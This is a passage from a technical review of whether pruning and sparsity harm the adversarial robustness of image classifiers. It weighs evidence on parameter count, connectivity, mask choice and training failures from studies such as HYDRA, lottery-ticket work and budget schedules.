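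Guo and colleagues tested the idea on networks trained without adversarial examples. LeNet-300-100 has two fully connected hidden layers, with 300 and 100 units, and LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network. Both classify MNIST digits. The first measure in the table is accuracy against the one-step FGSM attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The second uses DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. It is the average Euclidean distance DeepFool had to move a picture to change the network's prediction, counting pictures the network already misclassified as zero.

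| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy under FGSM | Average ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

Pruning made LeNet-300-100 more accurate under the ℓ∞ attack but brought its decision boundary 20% closer to the inputs in Euclidean distance. LeNet-5 became less robust by both measures. At lower sparsity, repeated pruning and retraining improved both measures for both networks up to a threshold, beyond which robustness fell. The Euclidean distance to the boundary sometimes dropped sharply before clean accuracy did.

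Robustness can differ between the two norms because sparse weights limit an attacker who may change every pixel a little. For a linear score with weights w, an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε can change the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, while an ℓ2 attack can change it by up to ε times the square root of the sum of squares. With 784 weights of 1/28, the sum is 28 and the square root is 1. With 16 weights of 1/4, the sum is 4 and the square root is still 1. If the margins are the same, the sparse score tolerates an ℓ∞ perturbation seven times as large but is no more robust in ℓ2. Sparse weights may have helped LeNet-300-100 in this way, although a one-step attack may also have missed stronger perturbations.

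These results don't show whether an adversarially trained network loses its robustness, because neither LeNet had adversarial training. They also test the universal law only weakly. At 98.2% sparsity, LeNet-300-100 had about 4,800 of its 266,000 weights left, which would raise the law's minimum slope by a factor of about 7.5 if the network still fitted the noise. The boundary moved only 20% closer on average over the test pictures, but the law concerns the steepest slope anywhere. High test accuracy also doesn't show that a sparse LeNet fits the noise, because a network can recognise almost every digit without reproducing any of the wrong labels in its training set.

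## Do width and connectivity matter more than the number of weights?

Researchers can test whether robustness depends only on the number of nonzero weights by widening a network's layers while adding enough zeros to keep that number fixed. On clean images, the wider, sparser network usually does better, until its units have too few connections. The evidence for adversarially trained networks is less direct.

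### More width with the same number of weights

Golubeva and colleagues tried three ways to widen a network without adding weights. Replacing each weight matrix with a product of two thinner ones usually left a ResNet-18 less accurate than the original. Narrowing alternate layers so the rest could be wider brought almost no improvement. Random masks worked best. The researchers widened every layer and, before training, randomly chose a fixed set of weights to keep. To stop small layers from disappearing, they removed weights from the largest layer until it matched the next largest, then from both until they matched the third, and so on.

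The table shows clean accuracy for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Every sparse network has 11.7 million weights, like the narrowest dense one.

| Width of first layer | Weights if dense | Dense accuracy | Sparse accuracy | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.7 million | 68.0% | | |
| 90 | 22.8 million | 69.1% | 69.6% | 49% |
| 128 | 45.7 million | 70.2% | 70.0% | 74% |
| 181 | 90.7 million | 70.9% | 70.7% | 87% |
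| 256 | 180.6 million | 71.9% | 70.5% | 94% |

At width 181, the sparse network achieves about 91% of the dense network's gain over the narrow one, with an eighth of the weights. At width 256, its share of the gain falls to 65%. Training accuracy starts to fall at about the same width as test accuracy, so the widest network seems to be harder to train. On the smaller datasets, width helped most when the starting network was small or the task was difficult.

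Their MNIST networks each have only 3,970 weights. Clean accuracy rose from about 90% with five hidden units to 96.3% with 80 or 160. The best networks kept more than 80% of the last layer's weights, where each hidden unit has just ten outgoing weights. If that layer had lost the same share of its weights as the whole network, about 73% of the 160 units would have had no outgoing weights.

Extra width also raised accuracy, to 92.7%, when the network had no nonlinear step between its layers. Golubeva and colleagues conclude that greater expressive power can't be the only reason for the improvement. However, five linear units can pass only five independent combinations of pixels to the ten output scores, so extra width does let this network represent more functions.

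Their own explanation concerns the network before training. A kernel measures how similarly a network's hidden units respond to two inputs, and the hypothesis is that a network performs best when its kernel is close to that of an infinitely wide dense network. For k hidden units and a share q of weights kept, the average squared distance between the two kernels is about

(1/(4d)) · [ ¼ (1/√q − 1)² + (d/k)(1 − 1/π²) ].

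The first term in the brackets grows as the network gets sparser, and the second shrinks as it gets wider. With a fixed number of weights, kq is constant, and the distance is smallest when q is about √(kq/(4d)). The network with 3,970 weights has kq = 5 and d = 784, so the best q is about 0.04 and the best width is about 125. This width is between the two best widths in the experiment, but agreement on one small network is only modest support.

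### The same test under attack

Timpl, Entezari and colleagues (*Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, 2021) used the same random masks and measured accuracy under attack. They started with a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and with a VGG11 and a ResNet18 at a quarter of their usual width. They widened these networks while keeping the number of weights fixed, trained them on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and attacked them with FGSM, PGD and two related multi-step methods, BIM and APGD. The widest one-layer network had 32,768 hidden units and only about 0.4% of its possible weights. On MNIST, that is about three weights per hidden unit, counting incoming and outgoing ones.

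With the number of weights fixed, accuracy under all four attacks rose as the networks became wider and sparser, and fell only at extreme sparsity, where clean accuracy fell too. Accuracy on corrupted pictures, such as blurred ones, and accuracy after random changes to the weights followed the same pattern. Timpl and colleagues conclude that sparsity itself does little harm, and that compressed networks lose robustness because they have fewer weights. They attribute the decline at extreme sparsity to loose connectivity between layers, which makes training harder.

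They also added layers instead of widening them, again keeping the number of weights fixed. The best results came at small depths. VGG networks had trouble converging when about 10% of the weights remained. ResNets, whose shortcut connections carry signals around the sparse layers, kept training at lower percentages. These differences are the main evidence for the connectivity explanation, because Timpl and colleagues didn't count how many units had lost their connections.

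With 10% of the weights remaining, few units should have lost all their incoming weights. A 3-by-3 filter that reads 64 channels has 576 weights, of which about 58 would remain, and the chance of losing every one is negligible. "Loose connectivity" in these VGG networks must therefore mean that signals weakened along paths with few remaining weights, not that the paths were cut.

The experiment is also a weak test of robust learning because Timpl and colleagues trained without adversarial examples and report no perturbation budgets. Without adversarial training, even the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified only 3.5% of images correctly under a PGD attack at 8/255. A gain from width in such networks may not carry over to adversarially trained ones.

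The exact pattern of connections may matter little as long as the network stays connected. *Correlation Analysis Between the Robustness of Sparse Neural Networks and Their Random Hidden Structural Priors* (Ben Amor, Stier and Granitzer, 2021) compared 600 sparse MNIST networks with 50,000 to 91,000 parameters, built from 100 random graphs with six kinds of initial weights each. Under FGSM and single-pixel attacks, graph properties such as density and average path length correlated only weakly with robustness. These networks also had ordinary training.

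### Units with no inputs or no outputs

A hidden unit is useless if it has lost all its incoming weights, because its output is then the same for every picture. It is also useless if it has lost all its outgoing weights. If a random mask removes 99% of the weights, the chance of a unit with 100 inputs losing all its incoming weights is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The chance is 0.90 with ten inputs and only 0.0004 with 784.

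Dead units also make the weights attached to them useless, and the damage spreads through the layers. LeNet-300-100 has 266,200 weights, and removing 99% at random from every layer leaves 2,662:

- The last layer keeps about 10 of its 1,000 weights, so only about 10 of the 100 units in the second hidden layer still reach an output.
- Each of those units keeps about 3 of its 300 incoming weights, so about 29 of the 300 surviving weights between the hidden layers still matter.
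- Those 29 weights come from about 28 units in the first hidden layer. Each has about 8 incoming weights left, which makes roughly 215.

Only about 250 weights, around 0.1% of the original number, can therefore affect the output. In *Connectivity Matters*, Vysogorets and Kempe (2021) call the share of weights that are pruned or useless the effective sparsity. They likewise found that randomly pruning this network to 99% sparsity reduces its effective size by a factor of about 1,000. SynFlow, which scores weights by the paths running through them, left no useless weights at the same sparsity.

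For clean accuracy, effective sparsity explains much of the difference between masks. When Vysogorets and Kempe plotted accuracy against the number of surviving weights, SynFlow looked better than random pruning and SNIP, a gradient-based method. When they counted only the useful weights, all three performed similarly on LeNet-300-100 at high compression.

At moderate sparsity the correction is usually small. Vysogorets and Kempe say it may be negligible when 1% to 10% of the weights remain, although LeNet-300-100 is an exception under random pruning. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) found that shuffling the surviving weights within each layer reconnected very few useless weights at the sparsities the study focused on.

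Connections can then break quickly as sparsity increases further. For the filter with 576 weights, the chance of losing all of them under a random mask is 0.3% at 99% sparsity and 56% at 99.9%. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) measured a similar change in AlexNet, an early image classifier, by pruning the parts of the network that compute individual features. The share of these parts with no path from the picture to the feature was 5.7% with 1% of the weights left, 29.8% with 0.5% left, and 80.7% with 0.1% left. Broken connectivity can therefore cause a sudden collapse that the universal law doesn't predict, but mostly at sparsities above the 99% used in the main robustness experiments.

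A layer with very few weights doesn't necessarily destroy robustness. Sehwag and colleagues removed the same share of weights from every layer. The first layer of a standard WideResNet-28-4 has 16 filters of 27 weights each, or 432 weights, so about four would remain at 99% sparsity. At most four filters could then receive input from the image, yet the network's robust accuracy was 47.3%. A filter with a single weight copies one colour channel, so three or four such filters can pass on the whole image, whereas four weights in a fully connected network would pass on only four pixel values.

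### Layer collapse

Layer collapse, the most severe kind of disconnection, occurs when a pruning method removes every weight in one layer even though it could have removed weights from other layers instead. In a network without shortcut connections, no signal can then pass from input to output. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, studied this failure in methods that prune before training and rank all weights in a single list.

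The layer that disappears first depends on the score:

- Random pruning thins every layer equally, so the smallest layer runs out first.
- Magnitude pruning empties the widest layers first, because standard initialisation gives them the smallest weights.
- SNIP and GraSP, two methods based on gradients, empty the layers with the most weights.

Tanaka and colleagues explained why gradient-based scores do this. For a common class of these scores, the scores in each layer of a simple fully connected network add up to the same total. A layer with 100 times as many weights as another therefore has an average score 100 times lower, so its weights rank lowest, and pruning in a single step can remove them all.

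SynFlow avoids this by pruning in about 100 small steps. It scores each weight by summing, over all paths through that weight, the product of the absolute weights along the path. As a layer shrinks, the same total score is shared among fewer weights, so their scores rise and pruning moves to other layers. A weight on no complete path scores zero, so the next step removes it. In principle, a network with N weights in L layers can lose all but L of them before a layer disappears. According to Vysogorets and Kempe, SynFlow kept a VGG16's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 above chance after cutting its weights 100,000-fold, to roughly 150. SNIP had failed by 100-fold (99% sparsity).

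Layer collapse can't explain the declines that Sehwag and colleagues measured, because every layer kept 1% of its weights. Their pruned VGG16 networks also stayed far more accurate than a network that always predicts the same class, which is what layer collapse would have produced.

### Large pruned networks and small dense ones

A small dense network has no missing connections, but adversarial training may fail on it even though it could represent a robust solution. *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu et al., 2019) showed this on MNIST. With ordinary training, the smallest network had a clean accuracy of 98.25% and a robust accuracy of zero. With adversarial training, it scored 11.35% on both, the score a network gets by answering "1" for every test image.

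Ye and colleagues then took a network four times as wide and removed whole filters during adversarial training until it was the same size as the small one. It reached 96.22% clean and 89.41% robust accuracy. Starting from a network eight times as wide gave the best results. Because they removed whole filters, the pruned network had the same width and number of weights as the small network that failed, so neither can explain the difference between 11.35% and 89.41%. The small network could represent a robust solution, but adversarial training from scratch didn't find one. Initializing it with weights from the large network didn't give it both robustness and high clean accuracy either.

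This result weakens the capacity argument from the MNIST experiment of Mądry and colleagues, in which very small networks also gave the same answer for every input under adversarial training. Those failures may have been due at least partly to training rather than limited capacity.

A larger parent network also seems to withstand pruning better. When Sehwag and colleagues removed 90% of the weights with HYDRA, WideResNet-28-10 lost 0.3 points of robust accuracy and the narrower WideResNet-28-4 lost 2.0. (Their text gives 1.4 points for the narrower network, but in their full results that figure is HYDRA's lead over magnitude pruning.) But the wider network also kept about 3.6 million weights, six times as many as the narrower one, so the comparison can't separate width from parameter count. In another set of their results, robust accuracy at 99% sparsity rose from 41.6% for ResNet-18 to 44.4%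 for ResNet-34 and 45.3% for ResNet-50, but again the larger parents kept more weights.

Their networks with verified training allow a better comparison. CNN-large has about 12 times as many weights as CNN-small, so some pruned versions of the two are nearly the same size. The table gives clean accuracy, then verified accuracy, for networks pruned with HYDRA on CIFAR-10.

| Weights left | Network | CROWN-IBP | MixTrain |
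|---|---|---|---|
| 210,000 | CNN-small, dense | 53.3% / 42.0% | 62.5% / 46.8% |
| 246,000 | CNN-large, 90% sparse | 59.1% / 47.0% | 65.7% / 49.6% |
| 21,000 | CNN-small, 90% sparse | 53.5% / 42.9% | 54.8% / 41.0% |
| 25,000 | CNN-large, 99% sparse | 47.7% / 39.4% | 42.7% / 35.3% |

At 90% sparsity, the network cut from the larger parent has more than 200,000 weights and is better on every measure than the one cut from the smaller parent. At 99%, with about a tenth as many weights, it is worse on every measure despite having slightly more weights than the other network, and those weights seem to be spread too thinly. Golubeva and colleagues found the same rise and fall in clean accuracy.

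The results on SVHN are less consistent. At the smaller size, the network pruned from the larger parent had higher verified accuracy with CROWN-IBP (42.8% compared with 40.6%) but fell to the level of always predicting one class with MixTrain (19.6% compared with 45.7%). The two architectures also have different layers, so width isn't the only thing that changes.

### Removing whole filters

Sehwag and colleagues tested structured pruning by removing half of VGG16's filters. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 51% to 34.7% when they chose the filters by magnitude, and to 38.0% when they used HYDRA.

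Removing half the filters in every layer removes about three quarters of the weights, because each remaining filter also loses half of its input channels. The narrower VGG16 has about 3.8 million weights. After unstructured magnitude pruning to 99% sparsity, VGG16 has only 153,000 weights, but its robust accuracy of 34.1% is almost the same as the narrower network's. The narrower network has 25 times as many weights and is no more robust, which you would not predict from the number of weights.

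Reduced width alone probably doesn't explain a 16-point loss, though. When Mądry and colleagues made a dense CIFAR-10 network ten times as wide, robust accuracy rose by only about two points. VGG16 at half its width should therefore be able to do much better than 34.7%. Removing entire filters probably destroys features that fine-tuning doesn't rebuild. The choice of filters also matters, as HYDRA's 3.3-point improvement shows.

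Ye and colleagues also found that removing individual weights preserved clean and robust accuracy better than removing filters or other regular blocks. This advantage depends on keeping the network connected. In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) pruned a ResNet18 trained on ten classes of photographs to about 1/64 of its parameters. When they pruned by magnitude across the whole network, clean accuracy was 82.4% after removing individual weights and 37.9% after removing filters. Random pruning reversed the order, with 48.8% for individual weights and 61.5% for filters.

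Broken connections are a plausible reason for the reversal. Randomly removing individual weights did no harm at 1/16 of the original size, where clean accuracy was 86.2%, but accuracy dropped sharply at smaller sizes. Some of these results are erratic, though. Randomly removing kernels, the parts of a filter that each read one channel, gave 40.0% accuracy at 1/32 of the original size but 64.1% at 1/64.

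### Does this contradict a limit on parameter count?

The universal law sets only a minimum steepness for networks that fit noise. A poorly connected network can be much steeper than this minimum, so differences between networks of equal size don't contradict the law.

Connectivity changes which weights to count. Useless weights can't help a network fit its data, so the law applies to the number of useful weights rather than the number that survive pruning. For the randomly pruned LeNet-300-100, that means about 250 weights instead of 2,662, which raises the minimum slope by a factor of about 3.3. For masks like SynFlow's, the correction is close to zero.

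The results do contradict the stronger claim that the number of weights determines a network's robustness. Ye and colleagues found a 78-point difference between two networks of the same size and shape, and the ranking of the networks pruned from CNN-large and CNN-small reversed from one size to another.

None of these studies widened an adversarially trained network while keeping the number of weights fixed, checked that its units stayed connected, and also attacked it with AutoAttack. If the number of weights limits robustness, widening the network this way should barely improve robust accuracy. If narrow layers are the problem, robust accuracy should rise with width until the connections become too sparse, as clean accuracy did on ImageNet.

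## Does training fail before capacity runs out?

A sparse network may lack robustness because no setting of its remaining weights is robust, or because training didn't find a robust setting. If two networks have the same architecture and the same number of weights, and one is robust, the number of weights can't explain why the other isn't. At 99% sparsity, such comparisons show that many of the worst results come from a poor mask or failed training. They don't show that better training could recover all the robustness that pruning removes.

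### VGG16 with 153,000 weights

Sehwag and colleagues produced several versions of VGG16 at 99% sparsity, each with about 153,000 weights. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the dense network had 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% robust accuracy.

| Version at 99% sparsity | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse network trained from scratch | 34.4% | 24.6% |
| Magnitude mask, then fine-tuning | 63.2% | 34.1% |
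| HYDRA's search from random scores, then fine-tuning | 65.4–66.3% | 36.4–36.8% |
| HYDRA's standard search, no fine-tuning | 66.8% | 35.8% |
| HYDRA's standard search, then fine-tuning | 73.2% | 41.7% |

The magnitude mask and HYDRA's mask make the cleanest comparison because both networks start from the same dense weights and lose the same share of every layer. The 7.6-point difference in robust accuracy therefore comes from which weights remain. The difference was 1.8 points at 90% sparsity and 3.5 at 95%, so the choice of mask matters more as fewer weights remain. The network with HYDRA's mask had higher robust accuracy before fine-tuning than the network with the magnitude mask had after fine-tuning.

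The network trained from scratch had neither a learned mask nor the dense network's trained weights, so its low score has more than one possible cause. Its main problem was that it had barely learned to classify, reaching only 42% of the dense network's clean accuracy and 47% of its robust accuracy. It withstood the attack on 72% of the pictures it classified correctly, compared with 63% for the dense network, although a weak classifier probably gets mostly the easier pictures right.

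On SVHN, the mask made an even larger difference. The dense VGG16 reached 90.5% clean accuracy and 53.5% robust accuracy. At 99% sparsity, magnitude pruning reduced these to 50.4% and 29.0%, while HYDRA kept them at 84.3% and 46.8%. HYDRA therefore recovered most of the accuracy that magnitude pruning lost, using the same number of weights.

So 153,000 weights are enough for 41.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack, and the count alone didn't cause the lower scores. But 41.7% may not be the best a network of this size can do, and it is still 10.2 points below the dense score. A better mask might close that gap, or the gap might be a true capacity limit. There are roughly 10^370,000 ways to choose 153,000 weights from 15.3 million, far too many to try, so showing that none of them closes the gap would take a proof.

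### How HYDRA searches for a mask

HYDRA freezes the weights of the adversarially trained dense network and trains a score for each one. The starting score of a weight θᵢ is

sᵢ = √(6/fan-in) · θᵢ / max|θ|,

where fan-in is the number of inputs to one unit and max|θ| is the largest absolute weight in the layer. At each step, only the weights with the largest absolute scores in their layer stay in the network (the top 1% for 99% sparsity), and HYDRA adjusts all the scores to lower this sparse network's loss on PGD examples.

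Adjusting the scores requires an approximation because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the true gradient is almost always zero. HYDRA ignores the cut-off when it computes the gradient, so the score of an absent weight grows in magnitude if adding that weight would lower the loss. The gradient measures the effect of each weight separately, so the search can miss weights that help only in combination.

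The scores initially rank the weights in each layer by absolute value, so the search starts from the magnitude mask and improves on it. The final mask still omits the very smallest weights, but it also drops some large ones and keeps smaller ones instead.

The result depends heavily on details of the search. When Sehwag and colleagues started from random scores, the gradients were much smaller and the final network lost about five points of robust accuracy. Leaving out the factor √(6/fan-in) lowered robust accuracy before fine-tuning from 35.8% to 31.6%. With only a few images, the search barely improved on magnitude pruning, and clear gains began at about 5,000 images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set.

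S2AP (Piras and colleagues, 2025) refines this search by minimising the loss at perturbed scores. This usually improved robust accuracy, which suggests that HYDRA's masks aren't the best available.

### Networks that collapse to a single answer

The VGG16 networks lost accuracy but still classified pictures far better than chance. Some other sparse networks collapsed completely. The table gives Sehwag and colleagues' figures for clean accuracy, followed by robust accuracy for MobileNet-v2 and verified accuracy for the networks trained with MixTrain. The comparison method is ADMM for MobileNet-v2 and plain magnitude pruning for the other networks. ADMM pushes weights towards a sparse pattern during training but still selects them by magnitude.

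| Network | Data | Sparsity | Comparison method | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v2 | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 10.0% / 10.0% | 39.7% / 26.4% |
| CNN-small, MixTrain | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 10.0% / 10.0% | 27.0% / 24.9% |
| CNN-small, MixTrain | SVHN | 95% | 19.6% / 19.6% | 52.5% / 33.7% |
| CNN-large, MixTrain | SVHN | 95% | 19.6% / 19.6% | 74.8% / 53.7% |
| CNN-large, MixTrain | SVHN | 99% | 19.6% / 19.6% | 19.6% / 19.6% |

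Scores of 10.0% on CIFAR-10 and 19.6% on SVHN are what a network gets by predicting the same class for every image. In the first four rows, HYDRA produced a working network with the same number of weights, so these collapses weren't due to size. In the fourth row, the magnitude-pruned network learned nothing, while HYDRA's version at 95% sparsity lost only 2.2 points of clean accuracy and 3.2 points of verified accuracy from the dense CNN-large's 77.0% and 56.9%.

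Both masks in the last row failed, but this doesn't establish a capacity limit, because about 25,000 weights were enough for a useful network. When Sehwag and colleagues used CROWN-IBP instead of MixTrain, the same architecture at the same sparsity reached 56.3% clean and 42.8% verified accuracy on SVHN.

### Why small networks get stuck

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that small networks often have robust solutions that adversarial training misses when it uses the full perturbation budget from the start.

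A classifier with one weight shows how this can happen. Let the input be x = 1, the label +1 and the score wx. If w is positive, the attacker does the most damage by moving x down to 1 − ε, so the loss is

log(1 + exp(−w(1 − ε))).

As w rises from zero, this loss initially falls at a rate of (1 − ε)/2, which is 0.5 without an attack and 0.05 when ε is 0.9. A robust classifier still exists at ε = 0.9, because any positive w gives the right label, but the gradient towards it is a tenth as large as it is without an attack. If ε is above 1, every nonzero w gives a higher loss than w = 0, so the best classifier gives every input the same score.

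Liu and colleagues proved a general version for linear classifiers with several classes, in which zero weights minimise the adversarial loss once the budget is large enough. The theorem doesn't extend to deep networks, whose losses have more complicated shapes. But deep networks usually start training with weights close to zero, and Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect in their experiments. During the first 2,000 updates of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, larger budgets led to smaller gradients, and the training error fell more slowly.

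Large budgets also cause trouble near the end of training. In the one-weight example, the worst input is 1 − ε when w is slightly positive and 1 + ε when w is slightly negative, so the slope of the loss jumps by ε at w = 0. For networks with smooth activation functions, Liu and colleagues proved that the gradients at two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, can differ by as much as

A · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB,

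where A and B measure how fast the ordinary gradient changes with the weights and with the input. The second term doesn't shrink as the two settings approach each other. Two nearly identical networks can therefore have quite different worst-case perturbations, and each may push training in a different direction. At the end of training, the measured gradients were indeed larger for larger budgets.

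Narrow networks can also fail to train because their ReLU units die. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If this happens for every training picture, the unit is dead and its incoming weights receive no gradient. Adversarial training makes dead units more likely, because a perturbation can't change an output that is always zero. If every unit in a layer dies, the earlier layers stop learning and the later ones give the same answer for every picture. Unlike in layer collapse, the layer still has all its weights. If each unit had an independent 50% chance of dying, a layer of four would die completely about 6% of the time, and a layer of 32 almost never would.

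### Raising the budget gradually

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is to start with a budget of zero and increase it during training. At epoch d of a period lasting D epochs, their linear schedule sets

ε(d) = ε_max · d/D

and holds the budget at its target once it gets there. On CIFAR-10, ε_max was 16/255 and the target 8/255, so the budget reached its target halfway through the period. A second schedule follows a cosine curve, which rises slowly at first.

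They tested small dense networks on MNIST with a budget of 0.4. One of the smallest had 4 and 8 filters in its two convolutional layers, twice the width of the smallest network that Mądry and colleagues had used. This network and one twice as wide failed to converge with a constant budget. With either budget schedule, both trained successfully. Each network had the same number of weights when it failed as when it succeeded, so the failures came from the training procedure. Ye and colleagues had found much the same on MNIST by pruning a large network to the size of a small one that couldn't learn by itself.

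The schedule helped networks of ordinary size much less. The linear schedule raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from 45.0% to 46.5% under ten-step PGD. It raised a VGG network's clean accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4% but left its robust accuracy at about 44%. The schedule therefore seems mainly to help small networks recover from a bad start. Gradually increasing the learning rate instead of the budget didn't have the same effect on MNIST, and some of those runs failed to converge.

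Liu and colleagues didn't try the schedule on pruned networks in these experiments, so we don't know whether it helps at extreme sparsity. CROWN-IBP also raises its budget from zero over 60 epochs. This may be one reason it produced a working CNN-large when MixTrain didn't, but the two methods differ in many other ways.

### The same mask with different starting weights

A good mask isn't always enough. Schmolli and colleagues trained three spiking versions of VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity. They trained two from scratch, one with random connections and one with the mask of a robust ordinary network. The third had the same mask, but they copied in the ordinary network's weights before fine-tuning. The table shows clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 with the full collection of surrogate gradients.

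| Mask | Starting weights | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Untrained | 87.4% | 11.9% |
| From robust network | Untrained | 88.2% | 9.7% |
| From robust network | From robust network | 89.5% | 26.1% |

The last two networks have identical connections, so the 16.4-point difference between them cannot come from the number of weights or the mask. The sparse network could represent a robust solution, but training from scratch did not find one, even though it ran for up to 350 epochs and took 40.6 hours. The whole conversion procedure took 24.5 hours. The good mask on its own performed slightly worse than a random mask.

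Part of the gap may come from the attack. Under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, the two networks scored 33.9% and 36.3%, a difference of only 2.4 points. PGD may have overestimated one network's robust accuracy more than the other's.

Training the original network against stronger attacks also made a large difference. When Schmolli and colleagues raised the attack budget used in its training from 2/255 to 8/255, the converted network's robust accuracy at 90% sparsity rose from 26.1% to 40.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.2%.

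### Robust subnetworks inside fragile networks

Sehwag and colleagues also used HYDRA's search on a VGG16 trained without adversarial examples. This dense network had 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The search removed half of its weights and left the others at their original values. The resulting subnetwork had 43.5% robust accuracy, compared with 51.9% for a dense VGG16 trained adversarially.

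The fragile network therefore already contained the weights of a fairly robust one, and deleting the other weights was enough to obtain it. But the search used adversarial examples to decide which weights to delete, so it was itself a form of adversarial training. At 50% sparsity, the search also had more possible masks to choose from than at any other level, and 7.6 million weights remained.

The related lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that can match it when trained alone from the same initial weights. To find such a subnetwork, or ticket, researchers train the large network, remove its smallest weights, reset the others to their initial values and train again.

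Ye and colleagues concluded from MNIST experiments that the lottery ticket hypothesis fails under adversarial training. *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that it holds for larger networks. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 ticket at 80% sparsity reached 44.5% to 45.7% robust accuracy, depending on the length of training, while the dense network reached 44.8%.

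The mask came from a network trained only on FGSM examples. That network had 89% robust accuracy against FGSM but just 0.4% against 20-step PGD. Retraining its ticket on PGD examples still produced a robust network, so for these tickets, the dense network didn't need to be robust against PGD for its mask to be useful.

Other studies report tickets that outperform the dense network. According to *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) found that tickets at up to about 96% sparsity can have higher adversarial accuracy than the original network, and Fu and colleagues (2021) found subnetworks that do so without any training. These results also suggest that the dense networks were poorly trained, since a dense network can represent everything its subnetworks can.

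The 2026 paper *Domain-Aware Pruning* reports that its sparse networks withstand attacks better than dense networks, and attributes this to a smoother loss surface with fewer directions for an attacker to exploit. However, it compares them only with dense networks that had ordinary training.

### A theorem about missed solutions

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that gradient training can lead to a fragile network even when a robust one exists. The theorem concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on unmodified inputs until well after they fit every label. The n training inputs all have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. The proof requires nq < d, where q is the largest absolute inner product between any two inputs.

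A robust network for such data is easy to construct. Each training input xᵢ gets its own hidden unit, which computes xᵢ·x/d − ½ and outputs zero if the result is negative. The unit's output weight is the label yᵢ. At xᵢ, only its own unit is active. A perturbation shorter than √d/4 changes the input to each unit by less than ¼, so the active unit stays active. The others stay off as long as q is small compared with d, so the predicted label doesn't change. This network has about nd weights, the number that the universal law requires for fitting noisy labels smoothly.

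Gradient training produces a different network. Each hidden unit's incoming weights become a weighted sum of training inputs, with signs that depend on the labels. As a result, all the units that raise the score point partly along u = Σ yᵢxᵢ, and all the units that lower it point partly along −u. An attacker who moves an input along −u therefore weakens the first group and strengthens the second.

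Every training input contributes to the effect on the score, so the effect grows in proportion to n, while the length of u grows only as √n. A perturbation of order √(d/n) is therefore enough to change the label, whereas the robust network withstands perturbations of order √d. With 100 times as many training inputs, the attacker needs a perturbation only a tenth as long.

Extra hidden units don't prevent this attack, so the fragility doesn't come from a shortage of parameters. But the theorem's assumptions are far from the conditions of the pruning experiments. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, which is too many vectors in too few dimensions for them to be as close to perpendicular as the theorem requires. The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial training, which changes the loss that gradient descent minimises. It shows only that training may not reach robust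 weights even when they exist.

### What a capacity limit could still explain

Someone who favors the capacity explanation can accept all these results, because much of the evidence for hidden robust solutions comes from networks with plenty of weights. HYDRA's subnetwork inside the fragile VGG16 kept 7.6 million weights, and the VGG16 ticket of Li, Wang and colleagues kept about six million. By comparison, HYDRA's VGG16 at 99% sparsity had 153,000.

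Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the failure that Ye and colleagues observed to a lack of capacity. They repeated the experiment with a small convolutional network on MNIST, and at 80% sparsity its accuracy fell to 11.42% and it assigned every picture to one class. A VGG-16 pruned by the same method on the same data trained well. This shows that a larger network avoids the failure, but it does not rule out a robust solution for the small one. Liu and colleagues used a schedule to fix similar-looking failures under a constant budget, so the small pruned network might also have needed different training.

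The results at 99% sparsity are stronger evidence of a capacity limit. HYDRA beat ADMM on all six architectures that Sehwag and colleagues compared, but its robust accuracy ranged from 45.3% for ResNet-50 to 26.4% for MobileNet-v2, which was designed to be compact. The better mask kept MobileNet-v2 from collapsing completely but left it much less robust than the larger networks. On SVHN, CNN-small at 99% sparsity, with about 2,100 weights, predicted the same class for every input under both CROWN-IBP and MixTrain, with either mask. A capacity limit is a reasonable explanation for these four failures, though they don't prove that no useful network of that size exists.

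Capacity and training can also fail together. Liu and colleagues found that smaller networks are more likely to develop dead layers, so removing parameters can make a robust solution harder to find long before it becomes impossible to represent. Extra parameters would then be useful mainly during training, and a large network could safely lose many of its weights once it had learned to be robust. This is a weaker claim than the universal law, which rules out smooth solutions however the weights are found.
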